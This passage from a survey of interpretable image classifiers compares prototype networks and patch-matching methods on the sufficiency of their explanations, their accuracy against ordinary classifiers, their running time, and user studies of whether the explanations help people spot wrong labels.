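Explaining more of the backbone is harder still. Boubekki and Clemmensen assigned each grid position to its nearest cluster centre and predicted the class whose centres occurred most often. With features from the last block of a ResNet-34, accuracy on CUB was 75.2%. Adding features from the two blocks before it reduced accuracy to 52.8%, so that version can no longer replace the original classifier. *PiPS* (2026) extends post-hoc prototypes to networks that label every region of an image, and again leaves the predictions unchanged.

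### How many matches guarantee the label

An exact list of contributions can still be too short to account for the label. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, define what a sufficient list would be. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the similarities between an image's latent patches and the prototypes. The facts must guarantee the label:

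for every image x, if the facts in E hold for x, then the network assigns x to class c

The explanation is subset-minimal if removing any fact breaks the guarantee. A different set of facts may still be smaller.

A display of the highest matches gives the similarity scores of the listed prototypes and a ceiling on the scores of all the others. If the lowest listed score is 3, every unlisted prototype must score between 0 and 3. To test whether this information guarantees the label, the program assumes the worst case for each rival class. It sets an unlisted prototype's score to the ceiling if its weights favour the rival, and to zero if they favour the predicted class. The label is guaranteed if the predicted class still scores higher than every rival. Otherwise, the program adds the next-highest match and tries again.

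Soria and colleagues illustrate this with two species of penguin and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 points and the royal penguin gets 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. The strongest match is the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8, but this match alone doesn't guarantee the label. Another image could also score 8 for the royal's beak but 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the neck patch, which would give the emperor penguin 137 points and the royal penguin 115.

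Adding the second-highest match, the neck patch, is enough to complete the guarantee. Every unlisted prototype must now score 3 or less. In the worst case, the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the crest scores 0. The emperor penguin then has 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points, and the royal penguin still leads with 15 + 80 = 95. A display of the best matches for the predicted class would leave out the neck patch because it is evidence for the emperor penguin.

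Real networks need far longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. On CUB, a guarantee took an average of 239 matches out of about 2,000 prototypes. On Stanford Cars it took 25. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was the only one where fewer than ten were enough.

A short list of the strongest matches does not rule out a higher score for another species. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the three matches listed for a red-bellied woodpecker contribute 16.9 points, and the lowest has a similarity of 3.890. Even if these were the three highest matches in the whole network, ten prototypes of another species could each have a similarity of up to 3.890. With weights of about 1.1, they would give that species up to 42.8 points. A longer list lowers this maximum, but presumably only slowly when thousands of prototypes have middling similarity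 scores.

Wrong predictions needed longer lists of matches than correct ones (352 compared with 217 on CUB, and 141 compared with 12 on Stanford Cars). Showing only a few matches therefore explains the label least well when the label is wrong. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long list as a warning that the network is uncertain.

They also tried to use geometry to derive more from each fact. If a latent patch is at a distance of 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 0.6 from a second, the patch must be between 0.5 and 0.7 from the second. These explanations consist of pairs of a patch and a prototype. On a sample of CUB photographs, explanations of correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, while those of wrong predictions needed all 98,000.

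Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the method to other networks. The table shows how many of the highest matches each one needed on CUB:

| Network | Average number of matches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, trained again | 314 | 218 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 38 |

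PIP-Net needs the fewest matches because its similarities can't exceed 1 and most of its weights are zero, so unlisted prototypes can add little to another class's score. The standard deviation of its number of matches is twice the average, which suggests that most photographs need only a few matches and some need very many. But on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a dataset of cats and dogs, PIP-Net needed more matches than ProtoPNet (131 versus 99). A method that starts with all the prototypes weighted for the predicted class reduced PIP-Net's number to 30.

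The few highest matches shown to the user are therefore not usually enough to determine the label. Soria and colleagues go further and call nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations misleading, which is too strong because their test allows every unlisted prototype to take its worst value at the same time. Perhaps no photograph could produce that combination, so shorter lists may be enough in practice. The listed matches did contribute the points shown, so they are true but partial reasons for the decision.

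The same caution applies to EPIC, whose short list of channels puts no comparable ceiling on the channels that oppose the label.

### The four approaches compared

The table compares post-hoc heatmaps such as Grad-CAM, post-hoc prototypes, learned prototypes and direct matching. C × S falls between the categories because it keeps a finished classifier but lets a trained comparator change the label.

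| | Post-hoc heatmaps | Post-hoc prototypes | Learned prototypes | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the computation | None, although some maps divide the class score exactly | The vectors enter an equivalent computation, but the training patches do not | Prototype scores determine the class scores; with projection, the displayed patch supplies the stored vector | Patch matches decide which training images vote |
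| Retraining | None | None for the classifier; EPIC trains one matrix | Usually the whole network, though some designs freeze the backbone | None for EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr |
| Effect on predictions | None | None if the network ends in average pooling and one layer of weights | Replaces the original classifier, so labels can differ | Replaces the original head, so labels can differ |
| Completeness | Shows where the evidence lies, not what it is | All vectors together give the exact score; EPIC shows only the largest positive contributions | All prototypes together give the exact score; the few highest rarely guarantee the label | The five pairs shown give an image's exact rank score; the shortlist and many votes stay hidden |
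| Known failures | Some maps stay the same when the weights are random; maps for different classes can look alike | Other divisions of the score are equally exact; features that the backbone mixes may stay mixed | Boxes can miss the pixels that matter; scores can depend on details people can't see | Shared background can count as a match; the right class may be missing from the shortlist |

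## What the matching costs in accuracy and time

EPIC and the factorised class weights do not change the predictions of networks that end in average pooling, so accuracy stays the same. A matching classifier replaces at least the last part of the network, so accuracy can rise or fall. The fair comparison is with an ordinary classifier that uses the same backbone and is trained on the same data with the same care. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

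### ProtoPNet on cropped birds

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and ordinary classifiers on the same CUB photographs, cropped to the bird. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs:

| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
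| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary classifier when that classifier was weak, but up to 3.5 points less accurate when it was strong. Later results often follow the same pattern, so a gain over a weak classifier is poor evidence that matching improves a strong one.

Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong ordinary network of the time that also used cropped photographs. The combined score can still be broken down into points from each prototype, but there are 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. The improvement is weak evidence of how much matching lowers accuracy, because combining several ordinary classifiers usually raises accuracy too.

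Cropping the photographs also raised the accuracy of single ProtoPNets by 4.4 to 5.8 points. On full photographs, they scored 72.7% with VGG-19, 74.4% with DenseNet-121 and 75.7% with DenseNet-161, and the three combined reached 80.8%. On Stanford Cars, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3 points of the ordinary classifiers'.

### Direct matching on ImageNet and on altered images

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr allow a more controlled comparison, because they use the same unchanged ResNet-50 features as the ordinary classifier and the kNN classifier. Nguyen and colleagues tested all four classifiers on ImageNet and on four sets of out-of-distribution images. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 pictures, mostly artworks, and ImageNet Sketch contains 50,889 black-and-white sketches. DAmageNet consists of ImageNet photographs with alterations computed to fool classifiers. For the Adversarial Patch set, they covered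 5% of each photograph with a round patch designed to make ResNet-50 classify the photograph as a toaster.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |
| DAmageNet | 5.93% | 7.59% | 8.16% | 8.10% |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |
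| CUB | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two patch matchers score 1.20 and 1.73 points lower than ResNet-50. On the four unusual sets they score 1.27 to 4.82 points higher, but some of that gain comes from kNN rather than patch matching. On the Adversarial Patch set, kNN alone gains 4.26 points, and patch matching adds only 0.13 with EMD-Corr and 0.56 with CHM-Corr. On DAmageNet, kNN accounts for about three quarters of the gain. On ImageNet-R, however, kNN gains almost nothing, and patch matching adds about 1.5 points.

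The result on adversarial patches also depends on which model the attack targeted. The attack optimised the patch against ResNet-50's output, which depends on the class weights. kNN and the patch matchers don't use those weights, so part of the attack doesn't affect them. An attack that targeted the matchers directly would probably do more damage. When Hoffmann and colleagues added noise designed to change ProtoPNet's predicted labels, its accuracy fell to zero.

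The patch matchers did less well against ResNet-50 in smaller tests of 5,000 images each. On ObjectNet, a set of out-of-distribution photographs, EMD-Corr labelled one more image correctly than ResNet-50, and CHM-Corr labelled 47 fewer. On slightly blurred photographs, kNN and both patch matchers scored 0.44 points below ResNet-50. The matchers' advantage on the four large sets of unusual images therefore does not extend to every kind of change. It is also small compared with the errors that remain, since even the best matcher mislabels about three quarters of the sketches.

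Patch matching lowers accuracy on CUB, where EMD-Corr loses 0.85 points and CHM-Corr loses 2.56, and both score below kNN. These results use a backbone trained on iNaturalist's photographs of animals and plants. With a backbone trained only on ImageNet, EMD-Corr scored 60.29% and kNN 54.72%, but CHM-Corr still scored about a point below kNN. Comparing patches with the earth mover's distance seems to help most when the pooled features are badly suited to the task, and to add little when the backbone already separates bird species well.

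### Many designs on one architecture

In their work on PCNN, Nguyen and colleagues compare C × S, their classifier with a trained comparator, with earlier designs. All the networks are ResNet-50s, pretrained on iNaturalist for CUB and on ImageNet for the other two datasets:

| Classifier | CUB | Stanford Cars | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 85.83% | 89.73% | 85.82% |
| kNN | 85.46% | 87.48% | 85.56% |
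| EMD-Corr | 84.98% | 87.40% | 85.57% |
| CHM-Corr | 83.27% | 85.03% | 85.59% |
| ProtoPNet | 81.10% | 85.31% | 76.40% |
| PIP-Net | 82.00% | 86.50% | – |
| ProtoTree | 82.20% | 86.60% | – |
| ProtoPool | 85.50% | 88.90% | – |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 86.40% | – | 82.20% |
| TesNet | 86.50% | – | 82.40% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 86.60% | – | 84.00% |
| ProtoKNN | 87.00% | 90.20% | – |
| C × S | 88.59% | 91.06% | 86.31% |

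Four prototype networks beat the ordinary classifier on birds (CUB). Only ProtoKNN beats it on cars, and none of those listed beats it on dogs, where ProtoPNet is more than nine points behind. Much of this literature covers only CUB, which gives too favourable an impression of these networks' accuracy.

C × S has the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but it adds an opaque second network to the ordinary classifier. Its result shows that adding this network improves accuracy, but doesn't show whether a classifier can rely on visible patch matches without losing accuracy.

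The comparator helps a weak classifier most. On CUB, C × S raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet by 11.48 points, from 62.98% to 74.46%, but raised that of the one pretrained on iNaturalist by only 2.76 points. Nguyen and colleagues also paired the comparator from the iNaturalist network with a ResNet-18 that scored 60.22% alone. The pair reached 83.60%, but accuracy was slightly higher (84.38%) when the comparator alone chose among the ResNet-18's ten most likely classes. Most of the pair's gain must therefore come from the comparator's better features.

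### Why the published figures are hard to compare

Pretraining data affects accuracy far more than the choice of matching method. In the PCNN experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 62.98% on CUB after pretraining on ImageNet and 85.83% after pretraining on iNaturalist. That difference of almost 23 points is several times the gap between the best and worst matching classifiers in the table.

The accuracy reported for ordinary classifiers varies widely between papers, even when the architecture and pretraining dataset are the same. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tested on CUB, Nguyen and colleagues report 62.98%, Carretero and colleagues 72.6%, and Janusz and colleagues 84.5%. The differences must come from how each group trained the network, including which version of the ImageNet weights it started from. A matching classifier with 80% accuracy would easily beat the first two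 baselines but clearly lose to the third.

Authors also copy results from earlier papers, which can lead them to compare models with different backbones. Carretero and colleagues compare OPAL with eight earlier designs and report each one's difference from an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. Their CUB figures for ProtoTree (82.2%) and ProtoPool (85.5%) match those in the PCNN comparison, where the backbone is a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. These are probably the same results, in which case the difference from ConvNeXt-Tiny doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes.

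Differences in tuning effort are harder to see. Every network has settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, and prototype networks have additional ones, such as the weights of the cluster and separation costs. Researchers tend to tune a new design more carefully than the older ones they compare it with, so the new design can appear better just because it was better tuned.

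### Equal tuning for three designs

*This Looks Better than That* (2024) addresses this problem with ProtoPNeXt, a common code base for prototype networks. It compares three designs: the original ProtoPNet with Euclidean distance, the same network with cosine similarity, and a version of Deformable ProtoPNet, which also uses cosine similarity. An automatic search chose the settings, using earlier trials to decide what to try next. Each search was limited to 12 days of computing time. The networks trained on 90% of the CUB training photographs, uncropped, and the search judged them on the remaining 10%.

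Cosine similarity beat Euclidean distance on all six backbones, and even the first settings tried with cosine similarity gave better results than the best ones found for Euclidean distance. The similarity measure and the tuning probably also account for most of the apparent benefit of movable parts. Earlier publications had reported 81.1% accuracy for ProtoPNet and 86.4% for Deformable ProtoPNet, which has movable parts. On a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, ProtoPNet with cosine similarity reached 86.4%, while the deformable version, with equal tuning, scored 85.5%.

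For ResNet-50, 86.4% is the better estimate of accuracy on new photographs because it comes from the network chosen without looking at the test photographs. The paper's higher figure, 87.0%, comes from the network that happened to do best on those test photographs.

Whether the tuned network beats an ordinary classifier, and by how much, depends on the classifier chosen for comparison. *This Looks Better than That* lists 78.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, which would give the prototype network an advantage of almost eight points. Against the 85.83% in the PCNN comparison, the advantage is 0.6 points. On ResNet-34, the tuned network scored 74.4%, below the 76.0% listed for the ordinary classifier. Because the search covered only prototype networks, the study allows a fair ranking of prototype designs but does not show how much an ordinary classifier would gain from 12 days of tuning.

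The goal in a second set of searches combined accuracy with a prototype score, which is the average of consistency, stability and sparsity. Tan and colleagues used the first two measures. Sparsity is higher when a network uses fewer distinct prototypes. On ResNet-50 with rigid prototypes, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Across three backbones and two designs, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points, and the prototype score rose every time. Many settings give nearly the same accuracy but prototypes of very different quality, as we would expect from Rudin's argument about the Rashomon set. At least on these measures, much of the improvement requires only a search for better settings.

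### ProtoQuant on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test for prototype networks than birds or cars, because its 1,000 classes have few parts in common. Janusz and colleagues published results in February 2026 for ProtoQuant, the network that learns a codebook on a frozen backbone. They compare it with the ordinary classifier on each backbone and with InfoDisent, which separates the channels of a frozen backbone and retrains the head:

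| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | 67.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | 82.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | 79.20% |

ProtoQuant loses 2.99, 1.27 and 0.57 points of accuracy. The smallest figure slightly understates the loss, because the ordinary transformer in the table averages its tokens to suit the comparison. The usual version, which classifies from the class token, scores 81.07%, 0.94 points more than ProtoQuant. ProtoQuant makes about 16% more errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 and 3% more than the averaged transformer.

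The backbone matters even more for InfoDisent, which loses 13 points on ResNet-50 but less than two on the other backbones. A method's accuracy loss on an older network therefore doesn't reliably predict its loss on a newer one. Janusz and colleagues suggest that a codebook works better when the backbone's features are already well organised. The three results fit this explanation, but three backbones are too few to confirm it.

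The baseline accuracy of ResNet-50 has also risen quickly. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2022 scores 76.13%, while the one in the newer comparison scores 80.85%. ProtoQuant's 77.86% falls between them, so comparing it with the older baseline would wrongly suggest that prototypes improve accuracy. Better training raised the accuracy of the unchanged architecture by 4.72 percentage points, more than the 2.99 points ProtoQuant lost.

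On finer distinctions, the differences are smaller and go both ways. Janusz and colleagues tested three backbones on birds, cars, dogs and flowers:

| Backbone | Classifier | CUB | Stanford Cars | Stanford Dogs | Oxford Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 84.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| | ProtoQuant | 82.5% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 97.1% |
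| | ProtoQuant | 87.6% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 97.0% |
| DeiT-Small | Ordinary | 86.9% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 96.4% |
| | ProtoQuant | 86.9% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 95.0% |

Across the 12 comparisons, accuracy falls by about 0.25 points on average. PIP-Net retrains the same ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone but does much worse, with 84.3% on CUB and 80.8% on Stanford Dogs. The Stanford Dogs result is a loss of about 11 points, so the loss of accuracy depends on the design as well as the backbone.

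### OPAL's gains and its baselines

OPAL, the network with fixed prototypes, seems to do better still. Carretero and colleagues compared it with ordinary classifiers using nine convolutional backbones on Oxford-IIIT Pet and the four datasets in the table above, but not on ImageNet. It matched or beat the ordinary classifier in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.94 points. Its largest loss was 1.0 point.

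However, the ordinary classifiers in this study are weak. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 71.9% on Stanford Cars, and OPAL raised this to 84.3%, but Nguyen and colleagues got 89.73% from an ordinary ResNet-50 and Janusz and colleagues got 89.0%. ConvNeXt-Base scored 82.1% on cars, below the 87.8% of the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, although larger networks should usually do better. Every network trained for 30 epochs with the same learning rate, which evidently suited some of them badly.

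With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL scored 85.6% on CUB, 90.3% on cars, 86.9% on dogs and 96.1% on flowers. These scores are higher than those of the ordinary classifiers in the same study, but 1.0 to 5.1 points lower than those of the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny in Janusz and colleagues' table. OPAL may make a network less sensitive to its training settings, but the results do not show that it improves on a well-trained classifier.

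Carretero and colleagues also tested a version of OPAL that kept the fixed class anchors but removed the two steps that link a prototype to one patch. It replaced the maximum over positions with an average and dropped the competition between channels. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, this version still gained 1.28 points over the ordinary classifier, averaged over the five datasets, compared with 1.56 for the full network. About four fifths of the gain therefore comes from the anchors, which a classifier could use without offering any patch explanations.

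Results from medical imaging are even harder to use for this question. Of the 101 core papers in the survey *Deep Prototype Learning*, only 26 provide explicit explanations based on parts or cases, and four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. Most of the others use prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from few labelled scans, so their results don't show how much accuracy a model loses by explaining itself. The survey also limited its core classification papers to those in leading journals or conferences, which probably leaves out many models with disappointing accuracy.

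### Running time

Learned prototypes add almost nothing to the time a prediction takes, whereas matching patches against training images adds a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues timed 1,000 CUB photographs on one graphics processor:

| Classifier | Seconds per 1,000 photographs | Compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 8.81 | 1 |
| kNN | 9.70 | 1.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 9.78 | 1.1 |
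| Deformable ProtoPNet | 9.98 | 1.1 |
| C × S, skipping unlikely classes | 28.95 | 3.3 |
| C × S | 64.55 | 7.3 |
| EMD-Corr | 1,927.69 | 219 |
| CHM-Corr | 6,920.76 | 786 |

EMD-Corr takes about two seconds per photograph and CHM-Corr about seven. That may be acceptable for a birdwatcher with one picture, but not for a company sorting millions. Nguyen and colleagues timed the same patch matching on ImageNet at 2.2 and 10.6 seconds, respectively.

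The kNN search itself is still fast on ImageNet, taking 17 seconds per 1,000 photographs with precomputed training features. Computing those features took less than 90 minutes on one graphics processor. They filled 9.8 gigabytes on disk, and the search used up to about 31 gigabytes of memory. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a direct matcher still needs the features of its training photographs after training, and the photographs too if it shows them.

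C × S is slow because it runs the comparator ten times for every photograph. Most of these runs are unnecessary, since the ordinary classifier often gives several of the ten classes a probability below 1%. Skipping those classes reduced the average to about 2.5 runs and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points, from 88.59% to 88.51%. Searching a random third of the training photographs reduced the running time by only about 10% and lowered accuracy by 0.24 points.

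Freezing the backbone cut ProtoQuant's time for one pass through the CUB training set from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds. For older designs, finding good settings takes the most time. Each search in the ProtoPNeXt study took 12 days of computing time, many times what a single training run takes.

### Whether there is a general trade-off

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* assumes that black boxes usually classify images more accurately. That still seems right for ImageNet, where EMD-Corr, CHM-Corr and ProtoQuant all lost accuracy on ordinary photographs. On birds, cars, dogs and flowers, good designs on good backbones come so close to ordinary classifiers that the training recipe affects accuracy more than the prototypes do. The accuracy lost by making a classifier interpretable therefore varies, and older papers report larger losses than are necessary with current designs.

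The accuracy lost depends on what the explanation is required to do, such as being short. With its full codebook on ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant scored 87.76% on CUB. Janusz and colleagues also cut it to ten codes per class and trained it further. This shorter version scored 86.07%, which is 1.7 points below the full codebook and 2.3 below the ordinary classifier. The size of the full codebook mattered much less, with 87.67% for 4,000 codes and 87.44% for 128,000.

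Carretero and colleagues found a similar lower limit for OPAL. With one prototype per class, it scored 1.04 points below the ordinary classifier on average, while versions with three, five or ten scored 1.25 points above it. Ten prototypes often did slightly worse than the best setting, so adding prototypes lengthens an explanation but doesn't necessarily make the classifier more accurate.

Requiring each match to depend only on the pixels shown can reduce accuracy more. PixPNet lost 6.4 points on CUB this way, although IsoPartFormer lost only 0.7. Most accuracy tables include networks whose patches draw on the whole photograph, so these losses are easy to overlook. ProtoQuant, for example, loses a little accuracy on ImageNet by computing the label from prototype scores, but it doesn't make those scores depend only on the patches that the user sees.

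## What people can do with the explanations

A classifier that loses a percentage point or two of accuracy may still be the better choice if its explanations help people notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do mainly with two tasks. In an accept-or-reject task, a person sees one predicted label with its explanation and says whether the label is right. In a four-way choice task, the person sees explanations for four candidate classes and picks the right one.

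Kim and colleagues use the term "distinction task" for a four-way choice, while Nguyen and colleagues, in their work on PCNN, use it for an accept-or-reject decision. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the first task and 50% on the second, and the same explanations can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Heatmaps and prototypes in HIVE

Kim and colleagues' HIVE framework covers both tasks. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, for 19 studies of 50 people each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet is an ante-hoc network that adds up evidence from small image regions and displays it as a heatmap. Participants never saw the species names, so they couldn't answer from their knowledge of birds.

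The table gives the results on CUB. The four-way columns show how often people picked the right species.

| Explanation | Four-way, classifier right | Four-way, classifier wrong | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | – | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | – | 66.0% | 62.8% |

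On the four-way task with correctly classified birds, Grad-CAM users did best by a wide margin. Individual scores varied a lot, but their 16.7-point lead over ProtoPNet users is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the accept-or-reject task, Grad-CAM users accepted wrong labels most often. Average accuracy across right and wrong labels was 59.8% for ProtoPNet users and 52.6% for Grad-CAM users, the latter hardly better than guessing.

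The Grad-CAM users probably succeeded on the four-way task because they could see which class the classifier favoured. A companion question asked participants which of the four classes the classifier had predicted. When the classifier was right, 69.2% of their answers were correct. When it was wrong, they identified its prediction 53.6% of the time but picked the right species only 26.4% of the time. The heatmaps helped people identify the classifier's prediction but didn't help them judge whether it was correct. Kim and colleagues report no four-way results for wrong predictions by ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, so we don't know whether prototypes would have done better in those cases.

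ProtoTree's low score is hard to compare with the others. Pilot studies showed that its full explanation overwhelmed people, so participants saw the path only up to the last two branching points. They then decided for themselves whether each remaining prototype was present, which led them to one of four species. To do this, they had to reproduce the network's similarity judgements. Participants understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of questions correctly on a simple practice tree, so the difficulty lay in the visual matches.

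Kim and colleagues also simplified ProtoPNet's explanation, showing the matched patches without most of the technical details. The simpler version makes the task manageable but omits the calculation that turns matches into a label.

The Grad-CAM figures that Borycki and colleagues list beside EPIC's come from HIVE's accept-or-reject task. Borycki and colleagues also ran a second study, in which people saw EPIC's explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and had to say which class the classifier had chosen. They did better than chance, but like HIVE's companion question, this tests whether people can tell which class the classifier chose. In the user study of ProDG, which generates pictures for each channel, Borycki and colleagues asked people to choose between an explanation based on the most strongly activated classes and one based on random classes, and neither task required people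 to notice a mistake by the classifier.

### Matched patches and prior knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues tested EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr on an accept-or-reject task with 709 people, about 60 in each group. Each person judged 30 predictions, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. They saw the predicted label, the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, up to five training images of the predicted class. Two additional groups saw the images that EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr chose, but without the boxes around the matched patches.

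| What users saw | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| kNN, nearest images | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| EMD-Corr, without boxes | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| CHM-Corr, without boxes | 77.56% | 65.72% |

On bird images, the boxes marking matched patches raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. This is the study's best evidence that patch correspondences help people, because each comparison keeps the same classifier and kind of example images. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who saw no explanation did best.

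Prior knowledge is a likely reason. Most people can check an ImageNet label such as "hen" or "toaster" by looking at the photograph, but few can recognise an olive-sided flycatcher. For people who can't, a marked patch may be the only indication of what to compare.

But the ImageNet result doesn't show that explanations did harm. Each classifier's users saw different photographs and predictions, so ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Nguyen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which post-hoc training examples helped people, compared with no explanation.

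Before every trial, all participants, including the group without explanations, saw training images of the predicted class. For ImageNet, they saw three photographs and a one-sentence description. For birds, they saw six photographs of the predicted species. The study therefore measures what selected and marked examples add to this reference material.

CHM-Corr users did better on birds because they rejected more labels. They caught 53.45% of the classifier's errors, compared with 41.22% for people without explanations and 33.22% for kNN users. They also accepted fewer correct labels, 85.99% compared with 89.87% for people without explanations.

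Nguyen and colleagues suggest that kNN misleads people because it selects images that resemble the new photograph as a whole, whether or not the label is right. The images that CHM-Corr selects are more varied, and a box around a patch of background may make people suspicious. In one case, both classifiers labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All three people who saw CHM-Corr's explanation rejected the label, and all four who saw kNN's accepted it.

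### Showing the rival species

In their work on PCNN, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images of rival classes help people judge a classifier's predictions. They recruited 60 people at their university to accept or reject predictions on CUB made by C × S, the classifier with a trained comparator. Of these, 33 saw five training images of the predicted species, and the other 27 saw PCNN explanations, with one image from each of the five most likely species.

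People who saw the rival species judged the classifier's predictions with 64.58% accuracy, compared with 54.55% for those who didn't. They caught 49.31% of the errors instead of 22.28%, but accepted only 79.78% of the correct labels instead of 90.99%. Both groups judged the same classifier and saw five images per prediction, so the number of images can't explain the difference. An image of a Caspian tern can look like a convincing match for a photograph of an elegant tern until the user sees images of other elegant terns, which look even more similar.

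In the earlier CUB study, kNN users, who saw examples of only the predicted class, accepted 66.8% of wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues cite this serious problem as one reason for PCNN, but they give the figure as 81.5%, which is the share of all labels, right or wrong, that these users accepted.

Better examples may help people recognise errors without making them doubt correct predictions more. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares ordinary kNN examples with examples chosen for features typical of the predicted class. Non-experts who saw the selected examples gave wrong predictions a lower average correctness rating (2.49 compared with 2.83), but rated correct predictions about the same (4.33 and 4.35). They also took less time per judgement (12.9 seconds compared with 15.7).

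### The same users at ordinary error rates

Half of the labels in the CHM-Corr and PCNN studies were wrong, but these classifiers mislabel only 11% to 17% of CUB photographs. The balance between errors caught and correct labels rejected looks different at those rates. The table applies the users' behaviour in the two studies to 1,000 ordinary test photographs:

| Explanation | Wrong labels | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected |
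|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 142 | 83 | 87 |
| kNN | 145 | 97 | 32 |
| EMD-Corr | 150 | 75 | 128 |
| CHM-Corr | 167 | 78 | 117 |
| C × S, predicted species only | 114 | 89 | 80 |
| C × S, PCNN | 114 | 58 | 179 |

CHM-Corr's users catch a larger share of errors than users of ResNet-50 without explanations, but CHM-Corr makes more errors, so its users still accept 78 wrong labels, compared with 83 for ResNet-50. They also reject 30 more correct labels. Of the first four groups, kNN users make the fewest total mistakes, although they were the worst at catching errors. With C × S, accepting every label would cause 114 mistakes, fewer than either group of users makes.

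These figures depend on people behaving the same way when errors are rarer, but people might well become more trusting. They also give both kinds of mistake equal weight. Compared with showing people images of only the predicted species, PCNN prevents 31 wrong acceptances but leads to 99 more rejections of correct labels. It is therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which may be the case for poisonous mushrooms but is unlikely to be for garden birds.

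### Whether people and classifiers do better together

Nguyen and colleagues also claim that a person and a classifier together can be more accurate than either alone. In their calculation, they keep the classifier's label when its confidence is high enough, and people accept or reject the other labels.

On ImageNet, people and the classifier together beat the classifier alone by 2.11 points on average. The gain was 2.53 points with CHM-Corr and 2.52 with ResNet-50 and no explanation. The improvement seems to come from giving people only the uncertain cases, since explaining those cases added almost nothing.

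On CUB, the average gain was 0.02 points. CHM-Corr gained 0.77, EMD-Corr lost 0.02 and kNN lost 0.74. With its users' help, CHM-Corr reached 86.25%, below the 87.38% that ResNet-50 scored alone in the same comparison. The claim therefore holds for ImageNet and for some classifiers on birds, but the results are not evidence for patch explanations in particular. People could only accept or reject a label, so correctly rejecting one counted as a success even though nobody had named the bird.

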